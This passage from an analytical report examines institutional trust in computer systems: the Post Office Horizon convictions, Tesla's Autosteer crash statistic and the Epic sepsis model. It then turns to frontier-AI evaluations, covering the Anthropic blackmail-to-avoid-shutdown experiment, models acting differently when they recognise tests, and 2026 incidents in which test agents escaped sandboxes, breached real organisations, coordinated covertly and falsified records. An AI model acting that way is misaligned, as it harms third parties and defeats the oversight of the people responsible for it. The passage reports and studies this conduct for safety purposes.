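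An August 2010 internal report by the manager Rod Ismay shows how the Post Office avoided looking for other evidence. Ismay later told the public inquiry that his task had been to list the reasons for confidence in Horizon. He advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, and any sign that it doubted its own system could halt its prosecutions. He may have been right about the consequences, but this reasoning gave the Post Office a stronger reason not to test Horizon as more cases came to depend on it.

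When sub-postmasters reported errors, the Post Office blamed dishonesty or incompetence. Either explanation was plausible for a single branch, since some people steal and many make mistakes. Hundreds of similar complaints were much harder to explain this way, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see them all.

A civil group action led by Alan Bates overturned the belief that Horizon was reliable. The 555 claimants obtained Fujitsu's internal error records, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the remaining wrongful convictions. Solicitors Journal puts the total at more than 700.

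It is uncertain how many of these people section 69 would have saved. The House of Lords held in 1993 that a store detective's evidence was enough to show that a shop's tills were working, so the requirement could be easy to meet. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the Post Office at Misra's trial, and he could presumably have vouched for the computer under the old law too. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says a different presumption could not stop a party from misleading the court. It also accepts that removing the presumption could help defendants question computer evidence. Under section 69, at least, somebody would have had to state before each trial that Horizon worked, and the defence could have questioned that person.

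The Post Office's acceptance that Horizon was faulty has not settled the cases over Capture, the software some branches used before it. In 2026 the Post Office opposed appeals against Capture convictions. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, by Flinders, reports that its chairman, Nigel Railton, argued that it was unclear how far prosecutors had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence. The government's compensation advisers rejected this argument, noting that the independent Criminal Cases Review Commission had found a clear case that the convictions were unsafe. Railton's argument concerns the evidence behind the convictions and does not depend on Capture having been reliable.

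### The law in late 2026

The presumption still applied in late 2026. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025, but its web page still listed no outcome in September 2026.

Several members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by proposing in February 2026 to bring section 69 back (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March they proposed a milder version that would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew it. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, told the House that she seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases (Hansard). According to a letter from her that he summarised, a party in France must show that digital evidence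 is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must pass formal tests before a court relies on its output.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, has been cautious. At its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked. They approved draft changes on the narrower matter of hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers. But the committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, left the hearsay rules unchanged.

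The committee has a point that proving every device worked would take a great deal of time, since nearly every prosecution now includes messages, phone records or camera footage. The Ministry wants any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude material that a device merely records, according to EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. The reform would then presumably cover Horizon's calculated balances but not text messages.

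American rule-makers drafted a Rule 707 that would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability standard that applies to experts. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on it for now and promised further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

### What carries over from Horizon to AI

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and engineers could find, record and often reproduce its bugs. Defendants who obtained the error log could point to a specific defect. But even the developer of a machine-learning system may be unable to explain why it produced a particular output. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry that such systems make the presumption even harder to rebut.

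AI also makes it less useful to ask whether a computer was "operating properly". A language model can invent a legal citation while generating plausible text as its developer built it to do, so proof that it was working normally would do little to show whether the citation exists. Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it both concern malfunction, but a court needs to know how often a properly working system is wrong on questions like the one before it.

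The problem of access applies most directly to AI. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest an error without proper access to the system that produced it (Hansard). AI may soon also help decide what material defendants see. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans to let police use AI to review and summarise the material in an investigation. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that the developers of such tools may keep their design secret even from the prosecutors who use them. If a tool wrongly marked an error log as irrelevant, the defence might never learn that the log existed. An AI tool could miss less than human reviewers do, but someone would have to check a sample of what it rejected to find out.

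### The 40 per cent figure for Autosteer

In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, hit a lorry crossing the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and found no trend that pointed to a safety defect. Its closing report of January 2017 also compared crash rates before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Crashes that set off an airbag had fallen from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, or by almost 40 per cent.

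Many people's default belief about Autosteer now came from NHTSA, a regulator with no cars to sell. In March 2018, after another fatal crash, Tesla wrote that the American government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 per cent. But NHTSA had counted all the miles that cars drove after Autosteer was installed, whether or not it was on, and had acknowledged this in a footnote. The comparison could not separate the effect of Autosteer from the effects of other changes, such as drivers getting used to their cars.

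In May 2018 NHTSA itself backed away from the figure, telling Reuters that it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness. It had made a "cursory" comparison to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, because a higher rate might have called for further investigation. That was a reasonable purpose, but such a check needs much less evidence than a claim that a feature prevents four crashes in ten.

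NHTSA withheld the data, which Tesla regarded as confidential, so nobody outside the agency and the company could check the calculation. Quality Control Systems Corporation, a small statistics firm, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained the data in late 2018. It published its results in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

The firm found that many cars had no usable record of how far they had driven before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had left out those miles but counted the crashes that happened during them. Suppose a fleet drove 100 million miles and had 100 crashes before installation, and continued to crash at the same rate of one per million miles afterward. If 30 million of the earlier miles are missing, the earlier rate appears to be 100/70, or 1.43 per million, and Autosteer appears to have cut the crash rate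 by 30 per cent even though it had no effect.

In the real data, 18 of the 86 crashes before installation involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles from before installation. Leaving out those 18 crashes lowers the earlier rate from 1.3 to about 1.0, so the apparent improvement shrinks to a little over 20 per cent. For other cars, NHTSA left out the miles driven between the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it.

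Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars appeared to have complete mileage records. Among them, the crash rate had risen by 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had discarded most of the data. That is a fair objection to concluding that Autosteer causes crashes, since these cars were a small and unrepresentative group, and the firm itself reported the increase with the proviso "if these data are to be believed". But the objection doesn't make the 40 per cent figure reliable, because the discarded data were missing miles.

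NHTSA said it was reviewing the analysis, but it does not seem to have publicly corrected the 2017 report. The agency's later actions show a less favourable view of Autopilot. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance and opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen controls on drivers' attention, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis.

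When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It linked misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. These findings don't show whether Autopilot raises or lowers the total number of crashes, because it could prevent some and contribute to others.

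NHTSA also found that Tesla did not know about every crash. Its cars mostly sent crash data when an airbag or similar device had gone off, and airbags go off in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record. Tesla had the most data of any company, but the feedback it received was still selective.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that regularly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although there was very little independent evidence about its accuracy. They already relied on Epic for their records, and the model came in the same software.

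AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. They also checked what would happen if the model raised an alert at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended:

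| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model would mainly be useful for finding patients whom doctors might otherwise miss, but it flagged just 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Timing probably explains part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors have often begun treatment, and the model's inputs included signs of that treatment, such as orders for antibiotics. The model could therefore seem to predict sepsis when its scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

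A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), measured this more directly. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The score was not independent of the doctor's judgement, though a doctor who suspected sepsis and then saw the score rise might reasonably feel that the model had confirmed her suspicion.

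Epic replied that Wong and colleagues had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and pointed to good results elsewhere. These are auxiliary hypotheses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the 67 per cent it already missed, and the threshold does not affect the AUC. The objection about tuning was stronger, because tuning the model to local patients could improve how it ranks them by risk, but it also implied that hospitals should not have expected Epic's published accuracy without tuning.

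A randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department provided evidence that the model could help. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) showed its alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and hid them for others. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. A mediocre model can be useful if a pharmacist acts on its alerts and the patients have only just arrived. A hospital that abandoned such a system after reading the Michigan study, without checking its own results, could have made the opposite mistake of trusting the model too little.

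The University of Michigan had already switched off the alerts in April 2020, when the pandemic caused a surge in them. No one seems to have published a count of how many hospitals did the same after the 2021 study. Epic changed the model in 2022, as Ross reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022). The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's dependence on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes dealt with the main weaknesses that Wong and colleagues had identified.

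### Costs, data and rules

| | Horizon | Autosteer | Epic sepsis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost of errors | Sub-postmasters | Drivers and other road users | Patients, and staff who answered false alarms |
| Who controlled the data | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Tesla and NHTSA | Epic for its own tests, each hospital for its patients |
| Was the belief in a rule? | Yes, in the common law | No, but in an official report | No, but in some hospitals' alert settings |
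| How outsiders checked it | Disclosure in a civil case | A freedom-of-information lawsuit | A study of one hospital's records |

The people whom an error could harm most had the least access to the evidence. The Post Office, Tesla and Epic held the data and could lose by publishing it, because the Post Office had convictions to defend and the two companies had products to sell. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they test their own models.

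Hospitals could check the model most easily, because they could compare its scores with their own patients' diagnoses without anyone's permission. Michigan's researchers published their study within two years of the last case it covered, while the sub-postmasters waited about twenty years for a judgment on Horizon. Access to data probably explains some of that difference, though the Post Office also had much more to lose than any hospital did by admitting its mistake.

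A default belief is especially hard to correct when a legal rule sets it. A person who sees ten computer errors can become more suspicious of the eleventh record, but a court that applies the presumption starts every trial from the same assumption and keeps it unless the defendant can produce evidence of her own. In the Beta–Bernoulli model, this is like deleting the record of past answers before each case. Only a change in the rule can correct the belief in general, and Parliament and the Ministry have other priorities. Rules can preserve distrust in the same way. Section 69 required proof that the breath-testing machine was working properly, no matter how many sound readings it had already given.

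### What these cases cannot show

People investigated these systems because something had gone wrong or looked suspicious. Systems that work correctly don't get public inquiries, so famous cases provide almost no evidence of how often institutions trust computers too much. If 1,000 organisations adopted systems on a supplier's word and 990 of the systems worked well, the records of the other ten would still look much like these.

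Some failures also never come to light. Without the freedom-of-information lawsuit, the 40 per cent figure might still be in wide use. Misplaced distrust is even harder to detect, because a patient whom a rejected sepsis model would have saved cannot know it and has no reason to sue. The sample therefore overrepresents trust that failed conspicuously and leaves out trust that succeeded and distrust that did harm.

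Hindsight makes the evidence look clearer than it was. A note about a software bug looks damning to someone who knows about the wrongful convictions, but in 2010 it was one of many documents about a system that handled huge numbers of transactions correctly. That makes it harder to judge how much the note should have changed an honest manager's mind, though it doesn't excuse withholding the note from defendants.

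A single history also cannot establish what caused the outcome. Nobody can rerun the Horizon trials with section 69 in force, or with the defence given the error logs, and everything else unchanged. The cases do show that trust can resist evidence for years, even when professionals are involved and people's liberty or lives depend on the answer. No experiment with a small cash bonus could establish that. To learn how common this is, researchers would have to audit a random sample of systems in use, including those that nobody has complained about.

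## How developers and researchers read tests of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, usually test for faults before anyone complains. Some tests cover conduct, such as whether a model deceives people or does harm to reach a goal. A tester can mark answers to tax questions against an answer key, but to test conduct she has to invent a situation, and people can dispute whether the model would behave the same way in a real one. Someone who trusts the model can call a bad result contrived, while someone who distrusts it can say the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

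### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study of 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model handling email at a fictional company reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, and three competitors' models did so in about 80 per cent. Anthropic wrote that such behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the passage.

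Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that the story pushed the models towards blackmail. They point out that Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They think the experiment shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work. They also think menacing stories make dull findings look alarming. For example, a model may waver when told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. It may waver in the same way when told to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, but people describe that as resisting shutdown.

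The objection is strong against the 96 per cent figure, which applies only to one story. It is weaker against the claim that pressure and a lack of alternatives can lead a model to do harm. A firm that wants to give an AI assistant access to its email needs to know whether those conditions could arise there. In 2025 there was little evidence either way, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

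### Good results and evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives people a reason to discount good results. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models distinguished transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. The researchers said that the models often "know" when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. Their criticism of the word "know" is fair, but a tester mainly needs to find out whether the model acts differently when there are signs of a test.

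Anthropic had some evidence that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, it told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. If the model labelled four out of five trials as tests, its overall rate would be about 16 per cent (0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1), even though it would still blackmail the executive in more than half the trials it labelled as real. Anthropic did not assign the labels at random, so whatever led the model to write that the situation was a test may also have made blackmail less likely in some other way.

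In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, published an experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the task looked like a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning so that it described the task as a test, and more common when they altered it so that it did not. The researchers concluded that the models' awareness of being tested might explain part of the improvement.

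Test recognition probably doesn't explain all of the fall in o3's rate of misbehaviour from 13 to 0.4 per cent. If o3 never recognised a test before the training, and afterwards behaved perfectly when it recognised one and exactly as before when it didn't, it would have to recognise 97 per cent of the tests to produce that fall. If it already recognised some before the training, it would have to recognise even more afterwards. That is possible, since a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, but it is a strong assumption.

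People tend to object either that a scenario was artificial or that the model knew it was being tested, depending on which suits their view, but the two objections are closely related. If a scenario seems contrived to a human reader, a model can probably recognise it as a test. So someone who dismissed the blackmail result because the story was artificial should not be much reassured if a later model passes the same test. Someone who attributes every good result to evaluation awareness should also ask how much of a bad result came from the story.

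### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming in general. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The field lost its funding after Terrace published.

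The ape researchers lived with their animals and badly wanted them to succeed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that people who study scheming are open to a similar confirmation bias. Most are sincerely worried about powerful AI, and many of the papers come from a small, close-knit group who expect it soon. They may therefore see rogue behaviour where there is a simpler explanation.

They support this with examples of loose standards. GPT-4 is often said to have decided to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although they may just have been bad moves. In a study of "sandbagging", where a model hides what it can do, researchers told the model to give wrong answers and it did, which could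 be simple obedience.

These examples show that some of the evidence was weaker than people thought, but they don't establish that confirmation bias was the cause, since researchers also leave out control conditions when they are in a hurry. Demonstrating bias would require showing that the same researchers demand more of a reassuring result than of an alarming one, for instance by asking them to judge a study's methods before they learn its outcome. Summerfield and colleagues did not attempt this. They also accept some of the alarming findings, including that o3 tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74 per cent of its chess games, and they praise the control condition in an Anthropic study of models that feign compliance.

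They anticipate several replies, including that a single example is enough when the worst case is what matters. They answer that nobody can tell a tendency from a fluke without repeating the test, much as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. This is right about tendencies, though one well-documented case does show that something can happen. Another reply is that models, unlike apes, are improving quickly. They concede that the comparison fails there and that researchers may sometimes have to publish before running every control.

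Another reply is that scheming could be so harmful that people should act on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues warn that this invites groupthink, because the importance of a claim has no bearing on whether it is true. But people can take precautions against something they think is unlikely. A developer that sees a 5 per cent chance of its model deceiving its testers may have good reason to delay a release, and doesn't need to raise that estimate to justify the delay.

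### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The AI agents being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta reported real-world break-ins during testing. The AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues had written their critique, recorded unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs of its own cyber tests.

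After these incidents, nobody could dismiss all such behaviour as fiction, because the victims were real and the testers had not written a story in which attacking them was the obvious next step. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of bad conduct than OpenAI's, because a model in a misconfigured test may have had reason to treat a real organisation as part of the exercise. The institute's figure is a rate, which Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, but it is imprecise. If the runs were independent, 10 in 122 is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. The estimate applies only to tests like these.

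Many of the agents in the OpenAI incident, like the models in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, probably had no legitimate way to succeed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many of these were probably impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

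Anthropic had closed off the alternatives deliberately, whereas OpenAI did so by accident. In an earlier case, in May, an agent in training tried to get around its restrictions when a spreadsheet task depended on files it could not open. Critics of the blackmail study were right that the lack of alternatives mattered, but broken links and missing files, which are common in ordinary work, can produce it without an elaborate scenario.

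People also disagreed about what the agents had understood. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. METR wrote its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The report found that agents had joined the attack even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Their instructions had ruled out any method but the intended one. Some agents also researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. This behaviour is hard to describe as following instructions, although OpenAI did set the goal of passing the test.

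The agents' reasoning shows that evaluation awareness doesn't always improve a model's conduct. They knew they were being tested, and METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test of its honesty but cheat when it recognises a test of its skill. To predict the effect, testers would have to know which behaviour the model expects to score well.

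The objection can still be made in a new form, because the agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers have. OpenAI says the system prompt and other software of its public ChatGPT service can reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, the security specialist Cris Thomas blames the people who lowered the guardrails and kept the test running, and says the lesson isn't that AI can't be trusted. But the incident can be evidence against both the staff who chose the conditions and the model that behaved as it did under them.

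### How OpenAI read its warnings

OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the break-in. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report. The "package service" is an internal system that supplied agents with software.

| 2026 | What staff noticed | How they classified it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated | Not stated |
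| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Not serious enough to stop the run | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, signs of an administrator-level break-in at the package service | A security incident | Took the service offline, closed known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered a breach | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
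| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Unexpected model behaviour, probably linked to the breach | Stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face |

The scanning alert of 27 June was weak evidence by itself. Models have to hack in ExploitGym, so staff would expect some suspicious traffic even if nothing was wrong. The message board was stronger evidence, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. OpenAI has not published why the responders let the run continue. They may not have understood what the message board meant, or they may have understood it and trusted the isolated environment to contain the agents.

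OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Responders had traced it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. That evidence hadn't reached the leaders, so they can't have discounted it. Even if everyone in an organisation reasons well, it can keep trusting a system because the people who make the decisions don't see the warnings.

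The classification also mattered, because it made sense to resume testing once engineers had patched a software flaw. But if a model keeps looking for flaws, a patch removes only one of its routes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had again reached the internet without permission. OpenAI first disclosed its involvement on 21 July, calling the event a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). Five weeks later it described the incident as a "warning shot" and listed misaligned behaviour among the causes.

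The call to Hugging Face on 17 July was a reasonable first step, though it looks odd in hindsight. Companies that hear of a break-in at a supplier normally ask whether they were also affected, and no developer had yet announced that its agents had carried out such an attack.

Some staff may have had less innocent reasons to carry on than trusting the models too much. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the employees' account is right, the executives may have believed the warning but put the schedule first. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

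Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. It set the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own response from the scope. METR did learn from several researchers that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's judgement of the warnings varies slightly between its blog post, which says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and its technical report, which says that they "could have".

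OpenAI also reports that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This result probably overstates how well the system would detect a new incident, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of this one to improve the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the engineers hadn't seen.

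METR had a similar difficulty with its own tools. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR warns that its report may therefore make the reasoning of the agents in the transcripts look better than it was.

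### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI acted quickly once it had connected its agents with the break-in. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI also changed its default from trusting the flagged activity to distrusting it. On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI will presumably lose some useful tests to false alarms.

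In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI barred internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out.

In late September, OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI accepted the results even though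 doing so cost it money, when it could have called the tests contrived and released the model anyway.

### Shlegeris's forecast

In August 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, published an essay doubting that a developer would stop using a model after catching it trying to escape. He imagined a company whose AI systems already did most of its research and whose safety team found good evidence that one of them had tried to escape. Colleagues would call the attempt a one-off, or say that the model was imitating stories from its training data. They would add that competitors were not going to stop. He thought the company would probably carry on, and further incidents might only make people used to them.

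OpenAI's conduct up to 19 July fits this forecast fairly well. Staff saw agents get around their restrictions in May, June and early July, and each time testing either continued or resumed after repairs. After 19 July, OpenAI locked away one model, paused the training of others and shelved a release, which fits the forecast badly.

But Shlegeris was describing a harder decision. His imaginary company would lose most of its research capacity if it switched off the model, whereas OpenAI's research model was a prototype that it never meant to release. The pauses lasted weeks. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on the market after shelving GPT-6.1, and Bloomberg reports that GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, less than two months later. The safety team in his scenario also had only its own evidence to show, while OpenAI faced a victim that had already gone public. The events of 2026 suggest that developers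 sometimes respond to such evidence, but they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if stopping threatened its whole business.

### Whether tests or incidents moved OpenAI

Before July, OpenAI didn't always treat a worrying result as a reason for more caution. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the "high" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Safety experts said this obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the obligation applied only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI may have read the framework correctly, but on its reading, crossing the threshold did not trigger those safeguards.

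The big changes came after an outside company announced a break-in and OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. This suggests that the incident did more to prompt them than the earlier warnings, though it was also much stronger evidence. OpenAI cited the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model as a separate reason for tightening safeguards, so test results also contributed.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 before customers could be harmed is the best example of test results changing a decision. But OpenAI made it two months after the Hugging Face incident, when state attorneys general were already asking for documents. Nobody knows whether the same scores would have stopped a release in the spring. It is safer to infer that the incident made people at OpenAI take later test results more seriously.

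Outsiders still depend heavily on OpenAI's account of its repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

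## What the findings mean for the design of evaluation reports

Writers of evaluation reports can make some errors of interpretation less likely, even though they can't choose what their readers already believe. The table lists seven methods. "Tested" means researchers have tried the method on people judging an AI system. "Indirect" means the support comes from another field or a related finding. "Untested" means only reasoning supports the method.

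| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State before testing which result would change which decision | Excuses that depend on the result | Indirect |
| Have readers record a prediction first | Reading results to fit a belief | Indirect |
| Put evidence of the test's validity beside the result | Doubts about the test | Untested |
| Give frequencies and a comparison | Scores that people can't interpret | Tested, modest effects |
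| Show errors that users would miss | Selective feedback | Indirect |
| Name the version and say when the result lapses | Trust carried over to a changed system | Untested |
| Have an outsider write or check the report | The developer's interest in the result | Indirect |

### Deciding before the result

Someone who decides how good a test is only after seeing the score can accept every good result and excuse every bad one. A developer can prevent this by writing down its decisions in advance. The developer of a tax assistant might write that it will not release the product if more than 15 of 100 answers are wrong, and that it will discard the test if two accountants dispute more than five entries in the answer key.

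The best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Around 2000, researchers began to register publicly which outcome they would use to judge a treatment. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because it is harder to show that a new drug helps when standard treatment has improved. The study also didn't examine how readers interpreted the reported results.

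Readers can also commit themselves in advance. Before opening the magazine, the bookkeeper could write down how many answers she expects the assistant to get right and how far she would trust a test of this kind. If she expected 95 and the score is 70, her note makes it harder for her to decide that she never thought much of such tests. In *Explaining the Gap* (2017), Kim, Reinecke and Hullman found that people remembered and understood data better if they had first predicted it and then thought about how their prediction differed from it. But better memory may not change what people do, as the face-judging experiment by Kovach and colleagues showed. It is probably better for the bookkeeper to keep her prediction private, because she might feel she has to defend one that others can see.

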